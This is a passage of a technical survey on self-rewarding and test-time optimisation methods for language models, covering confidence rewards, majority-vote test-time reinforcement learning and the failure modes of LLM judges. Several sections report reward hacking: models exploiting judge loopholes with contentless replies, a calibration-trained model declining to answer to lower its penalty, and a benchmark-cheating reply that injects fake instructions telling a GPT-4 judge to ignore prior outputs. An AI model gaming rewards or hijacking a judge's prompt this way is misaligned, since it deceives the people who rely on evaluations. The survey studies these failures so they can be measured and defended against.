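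The wrong solution is an example of fluent, ungrounded text. It correctly notes that 222 is divisible by 3, but then says that doubling 222 makes it divisible by 10. It gets 444 and says this is not a multiple of 3, although it is. Finally, it multiplies 30 by 4 and states that 120 has only the digits 0 and 2, as the question requires, although 120 contains a 1.

Ye and colleagues describe the reasoning behind 2220 as sound, but it includes the false claim that 2220 is the smallest multiple of both 222 and 10, when 1110 is smaller.

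They also say that the model was more confident in the wrong solution. The reward can't show that directly, because the program computed it before the model wrote either solution. It averages the model's predictions at the placeholders. Only the last placeholder comes immediately before the answer, so only the prediction there concerns how the answer starts, and none of the predictions gives the probability of "120".

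Even the size of the reward is ambiguous. A score of 6.375 could mean that one token has a probability of 99.2% and nine others have 0.08% each, or that the probability is spread evenly over about 590 tokens.

This is a single case, and Ye and colleagues do not report how often the reward favours a wrong answer over a right one. That rate would be better evidence about the method than one example.

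### What the theory adds

Ye and colleagues also analyse the failure mathematically. They define $J_{conf}(H)$ as the expected reward of probes around $H$, and $J_{corr}(H)$ as the probability that such a probe leads to a correct answer. A small step up the confidence gradient then also increases correctness if and only if

$$\nabla_H J_{conf}(H) \cdot \nabla_H J_{corr}(H) > 0$$

In other words, the method needs the two directions of improvement to be less than 90 degrees apart. This condition follows almost immediately from the definition of a gradient, but the derivation is no reason to expect that the condition holds, and no one can check it on a new question without knowing the answer.

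The second result describes a "confidently incorrect" trap. Suppose $H$ is a local peak of confidence and nearly always leads to wrong answers. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which following the confidence gradient leads to $H$. By the theorem, a search that starts in this basin ends at $H$, and so nearly always gives a wrong answer.

Most of that conclusion follows from the definition of a basin. The proof adds that the peak is stable, so neither small disturbances nor more steps will move the search away from it. It does not show that such peaks exist in real models, how large their basins are, or how often the search for an answer starts in one.

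The theorem also assumes a smoother process than the one LTPO runs, with small steps that follow the gradient until they converge. In the GSM8K settings, $H$ hardly moves in 20 rounds, while the probes jump far away from it. If the program keeps the probe with the highest reward, it can select a wrong answer without entering a trap, just because that probe is a bad one. This is the simpler explanation of the 120 example.

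### Does confidence pick out the right answer?

Confidence can track correctness in two ways. Across questions, a model may be more confident on easy ones, which it also tends to get right. For a single question, its more confident attempts may be correct more often than its less confident ones. LTPO relies on the second relationship because it only compares probes for the same question.

*CANDOR* (2026) tests whether a model's confidence tracks correctness in image generation. The researchers generated 16 images for each prompt and compared pairs in which one image was more correct than the other. The model was more confident in the more correct image 48% of the time on one benchmark and 51% on the other, where chance is 50%. Confidence had a strong negative correlation with image complexity, about −0.75, so the model favoured simpler images. Text models may behave differently, but the same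 test would be easy to run on LTPO's probes, using questions with known answers.

How well confidence tracks accuracy also depends on when it is measured. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) compares different parts of a response and reports that confidence correlates best with accuracy in the last few tokens. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) uses changes in confidence along the written reasoning to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It gives a theoretical argument, under simplified assumptions, that training with checkable rewards makes predictions more concentrated near the end of correct answers. LTPO measures confidence before the model has written any reasoning, which makes it fast but probably also weakens its signal.

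A model's ordinary training can make its confidence an even less reliable reward. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and preference training make confidence a less accurate guide to correctness, while training on example answers keeps the two well matched. In one group of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's answers to yes-or-no questions, average confidence was 94% but accuracy was 55%.

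Performance can rise and then fall when a model is trained with confidence as the reward. In *Trust Your Instincts* (2026), a robot model's success rate rose from 86.5% to about 90%, then fell below where it started. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) warns that reducing entropy beyond a certain point may harm reasoning.

Another approach is to compare the vectors with the question. Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?*, point out that objectives based on confidence do not check whether an internal state still contains the question's conditions. In their method, ReLAT, the model produces 16 vectors from the question and then tries to reconstruct the question from those vectors alone. ReLAT adjusts a small temporary add-on to the weights to make the reconstruction more accurate, and the adapted model then answers the question.

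With Qwen3-8B, ReLAT solved 22 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, compared with 17 for a method that passes internal states along without checking them. Reconstruction should work poorly from a vector that has lost the condition "only the digits 0 and 2". But Yuan, Jin and colleagues stress that successful reconstruction does not guarantee correctness. In the 120 example, the solution restated the condition accurately and still got the answer wrong.

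### Lowering entropy while the model writes

EM-INF applies a confidence objective at every token of the answer. Agarwal and colleagues take the scores from the output layer and adjust them with 5 to 15 steps of gradient descent to minimise

$$\max\Big(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j,\; \delta\Big)$$

where $p_j$ are the softmax probabilities and $\delta$ is a minimum entropy, usually between 0.1 and 0.5. The program then samples a token from the adjusted probabilities. The sum covers the whole vocabulary, so this objective treats a flat distribution correctly, as the least certain one.

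The update to each score is proportional to $p_j(\log p_j + E)$, where $E$ is the current entropy. Suppose the model in the baker example gives "7" a probability of 60% and "17" a probability of 40%. One step of size 1 raises "7" to about 65%. The process stops at about 80% if $\delta$ is 0.5 and at about 98% if it is 0.1.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that this adjustment never changes which token is most likely. EM-INF therefore has no effect on greedy decoding and only changes how often the program samples other tokens. Without the minimum entropy, the method would turn into greedy decoding.

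The table compares the average accuracy of EM-INF and adaptive temperature on five mathematics benchmarks. Adaptive temperature is a simpler method that divides all the scores at a position by the same number until the entropy is low enough.

| Model | Sampling, temperature 0.1 | Greedy | Majority vote of 4 | Adaptive temperature | EM-INF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2 | 45.1 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 46.4 |
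| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.5 | 40.8 | 40.3 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 23.1 | 21.7 |

EM-INF beat both kinds of ordinary decoding for all three models and needed only one answer per question. On AMC, a set of competition problems, it scored higher than majority voting and took about a third as long. On university physics problems, it scored 3 to 5 points higher than ordinary sampling.

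The reason EM-INF works is less clear. Greedy decoding has no randomness, yet it did not score highest, so more certainty is not always better. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that EM-INF also helps by reordering the less likely tokens when the model is very uncertain. But adaptive temperature cannot reorder tokens, and it did better than EM-INF on two of the three models. The benefit may come from moderate randomness, and the particular objective may make little difference.

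The best-known result is on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming tasks. Qwen2.5-32B solved 10.7% of the 65 main problems with EM-INF and 4.6% without it, while GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, solved 9.2%. These percentages correspond to 7, 3 and 6 problems. The 288 smaller subproblems give a more reliable comparison. On these, Qwen2.5-32B scored 27.1% with EM-INF and 28.8% with adaptive temperature, while GPT-4o scored 35.4%.

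EM-INF also reduces the variety of a model's answers, so it helps less when the final answer is chosen by a vote among many samples. Agarwal and colleagues caution that minimising entropy helps only where confidence correlates with correctness. Their methods for training Qwen2.5-7B to minimise entropy barely improved its score at predicting which statements a particular person would agree with, from 65.9% to at most 66.3%.

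If the entropy at a token is already below $\delta$, the objective is constant and EM-INF leaves the scores unchanged, so it doesn't correct false statements that the model is confident in. If the model favours a false statement with less confidence, EM-INF makes that statement more likely.

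## Can text that says nothing earn a high self-reward?

Text that says nothing can get high scores from several kinds of judge, but nobody has shown that optimising a model's internal vectors at test time makes it write such text. Li and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues report broken text or confident errors, but none of them measured whether answers became emptier. In Li and colleagues' results, LatentSeek's answers averaged at least 90% of the length of the plain CoT answers in every setting. This is only weak evidence that the answers did not become emptier, because a long answer can also say nothing.

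The closest measured case comes from training. In *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), a model output its confidence and then its answer. The researchers trained it first for correct answers and then only for accurate confidence. In the second stage, the reward rose while the responses became much shorter. One output gave a confidence of 0.003, followed by "I need more context and information to provide a proper answer."

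Under a common penalty for inaccurate confidence, a model can score better by declining to answer than by trying. The penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model attempts a question that it has a 50% chance of getting right and states a confidence of 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 whether or not the answer is right. If it declines to answer, which counts as wrong, and states a confidence of 0.003, the penalty is 0.000009. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes similar behaviour, including a hand-picked example in which the model gave up on a question in 6 of 8 responses.

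Such rewards normally need the correct answers, so they are not self-rewards. The argument that a self-reward could favour empty text depends on what likelihood measures and what language-model judges accept.

### Why the most probable text can be bland

Suppose someone asks a model why their bread did not rise, and the model replies "There could be many reasons" 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time, it gives one of 50 specific explanations, all equally likely. Each explanation has a probability of 1.9%, so the bland reply is the most probable one, even though 19 out of 20 replies are useful. In practice, the model can word each explanation in many ways, which splits the probability further.

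Length matters too, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token of a 20-token answer has a probability of 80%, the answer has a probability of about 1.2%. A 2% chance of ending the text immediately would make the empty reply more probable than that answer. Repetitive text can also be more probable than the answer, because once a phrase has appeared several times, the model may give each token of the next repeat a probability of 95%. Twenty such tokens have a joint probability of about 36%.

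Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured how often the empty string is the most probable output in machine translation. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. This let them find the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. The empty string was the most probable translation for 51.8% of them.

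Ordinary translation software had avoided the problem because its search was inexact. The standard method, beam search, keeps a fixed number of promising partial translations at each step. When it kept ten, it missed the most probable translation for 58% of the sentences, but it never returned an empty one. It scored 30.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100, while the exact search scored 2.1.

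The empty string was the most probable output for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens, as the multiplication would suggest. A stronger model reduced the share across all sentences to 26%. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens restored normal lengths, but on a smaller set of sentences, exact search with this correction still scored slightly lower than beam search without it (36.4 against 37.0).

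Repetition is a related problem. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020), Holtzman and colleagues found that searching for highly probable continuations of open-ended text produced bland, repetitive writing, and that each repetition of a phrase made another more likely. Larger models still had such problems. In *MAP's not dead yet* (2023), Yoshida and Goyal found that several kinds of degenerate text were still the most probable outputs of Meta's LLaMA-7B. When they searched only among outputs of a given length, the most probable ones were more fluent and closer to the topic. So the most probable text of a reasonable length can be good even when the most probable text overall is empty.

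These findings apply most directly to rewards that include the likelihood of the whole answer. Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes the advantage of short text, but predictable text still scores higher. If every token has a probability of 95%, the average is about −0.05, compared with about −0.22 at 80%, regardless of the text's length.

LTPO computes its reward before the model writes anything, so it cannot directly reward an empty answer, though it could favour a predictable first word. The searches in LTPO and LatentSeek are also probably too short to find the highest-scoring text. This may protect them, as beam search protected translation.

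### Contentless answers that fool judges

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the problem first appeared when a training run collapsed. The reward came from Qwen2.5-72B, which compared each response with the correct answer. The model in training came to write fewer than 30 tokens per response, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:", and Qwen2.5-72B kept rewarding these responses.

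Zhao and colleagues then tested ten responses with no content on five sets of questions. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in four languages. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer and the response, and decided whether the response was right. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved a response, both as an average over all responses and question sets and as the highest rate for any one response on any one set.

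| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Larger judges were not consistently better at rejecting contentless responses. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters judged well and gave few false approvals. Models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and those with 32 and 72 billion accepted contentless responses more often. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, approved the fewest, but its verdicts hardly agreed with GPT-4o's.

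Having a model reason before judging and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably help either. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B's false approval rate on GSM8K rose from 13% to 88%.

Hiding the question worked much better. Qwen2.5-72B's false approvals fell from 88% to zero on GSM8K, though only from 62% to 50% on a set of broader reasoning questions. A judge given both the question and the correct answer may check whether those two match rather than checking the response. If so, the error should be less common in a model that grades its own work, because its prompt contains no correct answer. Hiding the question wouldn't help such a model, since it would have nothing left to check the response against.

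Zhao and colleagues' main fix was to train a judge on examples of empty answers. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary judging examples. Qwen2.5-7B trained on this mixture approved an average of only 0.1% of the contentless responses, and its verdicts still agreed well with human ones. An earlier judge, trained from the same model on just the ordinary examples, had averaged 1.1%, so most of the improvement over the untrained Qwen2.5-7B seems to come from ordinary judge training. The truncated solutions mainly reduced the worst-case approval rate, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

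### An attack on the judge's prompt

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested "null models", programs that return the same reply to every instruction. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares each reply with one from a reference model. Their best null model won 86.5% of the comparisons after the benchmark's correction for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model at the time.

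But that reply imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, told the judge to ignore the outputs above, and supplied a fake instruction to "Output nothing" with two blank replies. GPT-4 tended to prefer the first of two equal replies, and the researchers arranged the fake text so that this preference favoured the null model. The fake text alone won 76.8%. The researchers then added a string of odd tokens, refined over 384 rounds of queries to GPT-4, which raised the win rate to 86.5%. Plain contentless replies such as "Pick me!" won less than 1%.

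So the attack is good evidence that text can hijack a judge's prompt, but not that judges give empty answers high scores. A loop that makes ten small updates is also very unlikely to produce a reply like the attack's by chance.

### Whether a model finds the flaw

Newer judges vary widely. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested seven open judges with 14 types of contentless response on 471 mathematics problems, again showing the judges the correct answer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one of the 14 types. xVerify, a specialised judge with only half a billion parameters, accepted no type on more than 0.4% of the problems. R1-Distill-Verifier, also specialised, accepted a lone "{" on 63%.

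A flaw in the judge matters only if the model also produces the text that exploits it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define a pattern's exposure, the expected number of rewarded responses per training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

$N$ is the number of responses in a step, $p$ is how often the model writes the pattern, and $f$ is how often the judge accepts it. If a step has 256 responses, the model writes "{" 1.2% of the time, and the judge accepts it 63% of the time, the exposure is about 1.9.

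Of the 36 main training runs, 12 led to exploitation, and in all 12 the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of those 12. The researchers saw exploitation only after planting contentless strings in earlier training data. The unmodified Qwen2.5-1.5B produced only 19 contentless responses in 174,760 attempts, or about 0.01%. Even if the judge accepted all of them, the exposure would be below 0.03, and the runs without planted strings showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

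At that rate, a model making 11 independent attempts at a question would produce a response with no content for only about one question in 800. LatentSeek's altered openings are not ordinary samples, so its true rate could be higher. The count also leaves out longer, vaguer replies in which no single pattern dominates.

### How more selection can make answers worse

A flaw that rarely matters in one sample can dominate when a program picks the highest score from many. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse this for best-of-N. They convert each score into a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1 among the model's ordinary outputs. If $r(u)$ is the true quality of outputs at that percentile, the expected quality of the best-scoring output among $n$ samples is

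$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n\,u^{n-1}\, du$$

The factor $n\,u^{n-1}$ is the probability density of the highest of $n$ percentiles. As $n$ grows, almost all of its weight moves to the top scores, so only the quality of the top-scoring outputs matters.

In an invented example, each output in the lower 95% has a true quality equal to its percentile, and the top 5% are worthless replies that the judge overrates. The formula then gives $f(n) = \frac{n}{n+1}\,0.95^{\,n+1}$.

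| Samples | Average score (percentile) | Chance of a worthless reply | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 96% | 0.04 |

The score keeps rising with more samples, but true quality peaks at four and then collapses. The first few samples mostly help the program avoid poor answers. After that, extra samples mostly lead it to pick answers that the judge scores too highly.

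Under the theorem, true quality either moves steadily in one direction or reverses direction exactly once as selection gets stronger. Steady improvement is therefore possible, and a perfect judge would produce it, so the paper's abstract overstates the result by calling this rise and fall "inevitable". In experiments with small, noisy reward models, true quality sometimes rose and then fell. Where the reward model disagreed with the true standard throughout, the best choice was not to select at all.

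Where the peak falls in the example depends on how common worthless, high-scoring outputs are. If they make up the top 0.1% of outputs, the peak moves from 4 samples to about 31. At Qwen2.5-1.5B's natural rate of contentless responses, it moves to about 95. Plausible wrong answers are far more common than contentless responses, so they would probably lower quality at much smaller sample counts.

LatentSeek also optimizes the reward less strongly than best-of-N, because it returns the first answer that passes instead of the highest-scoring one. In the simple model of stopping described earlier, its accuracy levels off but does not fall. LTPO is more vulnerable to errors in the reward, since it keeps the vectors with the highest reward.

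Khalaf and colleagues propose either setting the number of samples at the turning point or picking a sample at random, with higher-scoring samples more likely to be picked. Both methods need to be tuned on outputs whose true quality is known. A self-rewarding method could use questions with known answers for this, but the best setting might differ for new questions. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the score of responses that are unusual for the model. This should catch a lone ":" and perhaps LatentSeek's broken openings, but it is less suited to stock phrases, because they are not unusual.

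### When the model judges itself

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured how often a model approves its own mistakes. Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K questions in a format that suppressed its working, so only 21% of its answers were right. The model then judged them without seeing the correct answers, and approved 65% of the wrong ones.

Other models made many of the same mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B approved 48% of these wrong answers, and Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, approved 76%. If the three judges erred independently, all three would approve about 24% of the wrong answers, but all three approved 44%. Adding judges from other companies therefore catches fewer wrong answers than it would if their errors were independent.

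When Zhou trained Qwen3-4B to prefer answers that the model itself approved, its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers that it now approved were shorter on average, but they were well-formed and contained faulty arithmetic, not empty. This is the most relevant evidence for cases where a model must give a definite answer, and it suggests that training a model on its own approval leads to ungrounded text.

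Self-preference, where a judge rates its own text higher than equally good text from another model, is a separate concern. Zhou's figures do not isolate it, but they show no obvious sign of it, because Gemma approved more of Qwen's wrong answers than Qwen did. However, Lu and colleagues, whom Zhou cites, found that checking by a different family of models was more reliable than self-checking.

The effect of self-preference would also depend on the method. In best-of-N, the same model writes all the candidates, so an equal bonus for each would not change which one is chosen. In LatentSeek, the same bonus could raise a bad answer's score above the threshold and end the search. If the preference is for familiar wording, the bonus would vary between answers, and stock phrases would benefit most. This last claim is speculation, since none of the experiments here test it.

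In Zhou's tests, the judge let through only 1% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's. When the prompt merely told it to recompute the answer, it let through 72%, which suggests that LatentSeek's similar calculation check may also be weak. A reply with no content should fail the commit-first test because it has no answer to match.

Test-time methods that don't update the weights have another protection, because they carry nothing over from one question to the next. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that self-generated labels can work when a model's errors are specific to individual questions, and should fail when the errors are shared. A phrase that the judge accepts for every question is an extreme case of a shared error. During training, each reward for that phrase makes it more likely on the next question. This effect cannot build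 up across questions in LatentSeek, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

The simplest protection against empty text is a task that requires a final answer, as mathematics benchmarks do. A blank reply has no answer, so it should fail both GradCuit's judge and LatentSeek's completeness check. Empty reasoning can still pass if an answer follows it, as in "After careful consideration, the answer is 7". The experiments on LatentSeek, LTPO and GradCuit did not cover requests for advice, summaries or essays, which usually have no final answer to extract.

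## What happens when self-rewards change the weights?

LatentSeek, LTPO and EM-INF keep the model's weights frozen. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL; Zuo et al., April 2025) updates the weights, so each question can change how the model answers all the others.

### How TTRL learns from a vote

TTRL uses the agreement reward. For each test question $x$, the program samples 64 answers and sets $R(y,\hat a)$ to 1 if the answer $y$ matches the majority answer $\hat a$, and to 0 otherwise. It keeps 32 of the 64 answers and uses them to update the weights $\theta$ with a policy gradient:

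$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(y,\hat a)\big]$$

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the average reward for the same question. The program goes through the test set many times, and each new vote comes from the updated model.

Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each benchmark. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after training, averaged over 16 sampled answers per question.

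| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

These gains are much larger than those from adjusting hidden states, at least in mathematics. The trained models also did better than majority votes by the original models. On AMC, single answers from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B beat a majority vote of 16 answers from the original model by more than 20 points in accuracy. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's results came close to those from training on the real answers to the test questions.

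Part of the gain probably comes from the model learning to finish its answers. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 26% of the easiest problems, compared with 36% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71% were right. The untrained model probably did worse on the easiest problems because it often ran out of space or never stated its answer clearly, rather than because it lacked mathematical knowledge. Training on the vote can correct these problems quickly.

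### Five wrong answers against three right ones

Suppose a model answers the baker question eight times, giving "17" five times and the correct "7" three times. The vote makes "17" the label. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the starting probabilities match the samples and the program adjusts only the two output scores, with a step size of 1.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples giving "17" | 5 | 6 |
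| Samples giving "7" | 3 | 2 |
| Average reward | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Each "17", relative to the average | +0.375 | +0.25 |
| Each "7", relative to the average | −0.625 | −0.75 |
| Probability of "17" after the update | 73% | 79% |

The first update raises the probability of "17" from 62.5% to 73%, so about six of the next eight samples give that answer. The average reward rises even though the probability of the right answer falls from 37.5% to 27%, and then to 21% after the second update. If the rewards had come from an answer key, the first update would have been equally large in the opposite direction, lowering the probability of "17" to 51%.

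*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under a majority reward, the probability of the most likely answer converges to 1 during training, whether or not that answer is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same effect, with a popular wrong answer gaining votes each round, and uses checks by an external tool to break the cycle.

A wrong label does less damage when the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose the eight samples are "17" twice, "7" once and five other wrong answers, all different. The label is still "17", but the five other wrong answers correctly get a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". At the start of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

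The 92% accuracy of the rewards is less impressive than it sounds, because only about 13% of this model's answers were right. A program that gave every answer a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time, and the model would have learned nothing from it. The few incorrect rewards matter more than their number suggests, because they include every reward of 1 for a wrong answer.

### How an error outlasts its question

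TTRL's updates stay in the weights, so a wrong label can affect the model's output for other questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* found that when each update covered 64 to 128 questions, less than 1% of the change in the model's output for a question came from that question's own contribution. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question but contributes to the changes in all the others.

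Training also makes the samples more alike. Before training, agreement among samples is some evidence that an answer is right, but afterwards they may agree simply because training rewarded agreement. In the same study, researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on identical questions, one with votes and one with the answer key. The gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 points in the copy trained on votes, but stayed at 9 to 10 points in the other.

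Once all eight samples have the answer 17, every reward equals the average and the question no longer contributes to the update. After that, only updates from other questions can change the answer.

### Right answers that disappear early

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through training instead of looking only at average accuracy. Across three models and two benchmarks, 44.5% of the problems were ones the model could already solve and kept solving. The model got worse on another 21.6% and went from failure to success on only 0.7%.

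The damage depended heavily on the model. These are the results for MATH-500:

| Model | Problems that got worse | Problems newly learned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The extinction window is the early period in which the right answer still wins some votes. Among problems that Llama-3.2-3B got worse at or never solved, the right answer won the vote about 58% of the time at first and almost never in the last third of training. Lin and colleagues call the loss irreversible, although they observed only that such problems "rarely recover".

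Average accuracy doesn't reveal that the model got worse on some problems. Llama-3.2-3B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, because the model became more consistent on problems it could already solve. But it can't have lost the ability to solve all the problems it got worse on. If the final score and the share of worsened problems describe the same point in training, the model must still have solved the worsened problems at least 11% of the time, even if it got every other problem right on every attempt.

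Lin and colleagues detect the window without an answer key by using the flip rate, which is how often the majority answer changes from one step to the next. It rises while several answers are similarly common and falls when one becomes dominant. A low flip rate is a warning that the labels are about to become fixed, but it doesn't show whether they are correct.

Their method, TTRL-Guard, makes three changes:

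- It reduces the reward while a question's label keeps changing.
- It gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. In the baker example, "7" would qualify.
- It randomly skips updates on questions where answers once competed and one now dominates.

TTRL-Guard achieved higher average accuracy than TTRL on four mathematics benchmarks: 29.2% versus 24.1% for Llama-3.2-3B, 45.5% versus 42.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 59.7% versus 57.6% for Qwen3-4B. The advertised 54% improvement on AIME 2025 is a relative gain, from 15.6% to 24.1%, for one model on 30 problems. Lin and colleagues find that the window matters most when the model initially solves 30–70% of the problems.

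### Which wrong votes can better counting correct?

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) distinguishes two reasons a label can be wrong. The model may be more likely to give the right answer, but an unlucky set of samples may contain more wrong ones. Or the model may be more likely to give the wrong answer, so the vote produces a wrong label even when the samples are representative.

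With two possible answers, let $\rho$ be the probability that a single sample is right. The probability that a vote of $m$ samples differs from the answer the model favours is at most

$$e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}$$

More samples therefore make the vote settle on the model's favourite answer, whatever it is. The table gives the exact effect in two cases.

| One sample is right | Vote of 9 is right | Vote of 65 is right |
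|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 73% | 95% |
| 37.5% of the time | 22% | 2% |

The bottom row is the baker question. A larger vote makes the wrong label almost certain, and correcting it generally takes information from outside the model, because a decisive majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong. The paper's method therefore addresses only unlucky samples, by updating more cautiously when a vote is close. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

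Other researchers try to recover right answers that lose the vote. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026) proves that a voted reward can never carry more information about correctness than the full set of answers. For example, if a wrong answer gets seven votes and the right one gets four, the right one gets a reward of zero, the same as a random guess. No useful information is lost when the vote is right, because the voted rewards are then identical to the true ones.

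Their method, DARE, rewards each answer according to its share of the samples and the model's confidence in the text leading to it, and adds a bonus for answers that are rare but confident. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 44.2% over five benchmarks with DARE, compared with 41.5% with TTRL, and Qwen3-1.7B averaged 50.6%, compared with 48.6%. In the baker example, if the model is equally confident in both answers, "17" always gets at least as large a reward as "7", even with the bonus for rarity. DARE therefore helps here only if the model is more confident in the correct answer, "7".

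Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, look for groups of solutions that support one another. CoRE links samples that reach the same answer, and strengthens a link if the two solutions use similar wording and the model was confident in both. An iterative procedure then moves weight towards the best-connected group, whose answer becomes the label. In a simplified analysis that ignores confidence, a right group of $n$ solutions beats a wrong group of $m$ only if

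$$c_{\text{right}} > \frac{m-1}{n-1}\,c_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $c$ is the strength of the links within a group. With three right solutions against five wrong ones, the links between the right ones must be more than twice as strong. Similar wording can't achieve this, because CoRE compares weighted counts of words and phrases, which are never negative, and its formula then keeps every link between half strength and full strength. But if the model's confidence gives the right solutions twice the weight, their links need to be only slightly stronger than the others.

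CoRE did slightly better than plain voting on average. Over 42 combinations of model and benchmark, with three runs each, it improved on the untrained models by 21.7 points, while voting improved on them by 20.4. It beat voting by up to 7.5 points where the samples disagreed, and needed 54–70% fewer steps to reach the accuracy at which voting levelled off. On the 18 combinations with mathematics-specialised models, using the links without confidence gained 19.8 points, confidence-weighted voting gained 20.4, and the full method gained 21.6. CoRE did worse than voting in some cases, such as science questions with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (23.6% against 27.6%).

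Plain voting already provides most of the available improvement, and the better counting methods add 1 to 5 points on average. DARE and CoRE also rely on confidence to identify correct answers that are in the minority, but confidence is unreliable for a single question.

### Training on confidence

Rewarding confidence directly can also work for a while. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared confidence rewards with vote rewards on four mathematics benchmarks. Qwen3-8B averaged 47.6% before training, 52.1% after training on confidence and 58.2% after training on votes. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the figures were 17.5%, 28.9% and 37.0%.

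To see what happens over a longer run, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained several Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems with three confidence rewards, including low entropy at each token. They showed that under certain assumptions all three rewards make the model's choices less varied. Performance generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level.

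Their breakdown of one model's answers explains the early rise. The table counts Qwen2.5-3B's answers to MATH-500.

| Training steps | Right answers | Right answers in the required format | All responses in the wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 291 | 260 | 67 |
| 20 | 289 | 288 | 3 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 | 2 |

In the first 20 steps, the model learned to put its answer in the right format, but it solved no more problems. By step 40, it had lost about 30 right answers. (Zhang and colleagues give a larger drop, to 235, but their counts by format add up to 261 right and 235 wrong, so they appear to have swapped the two totals.)

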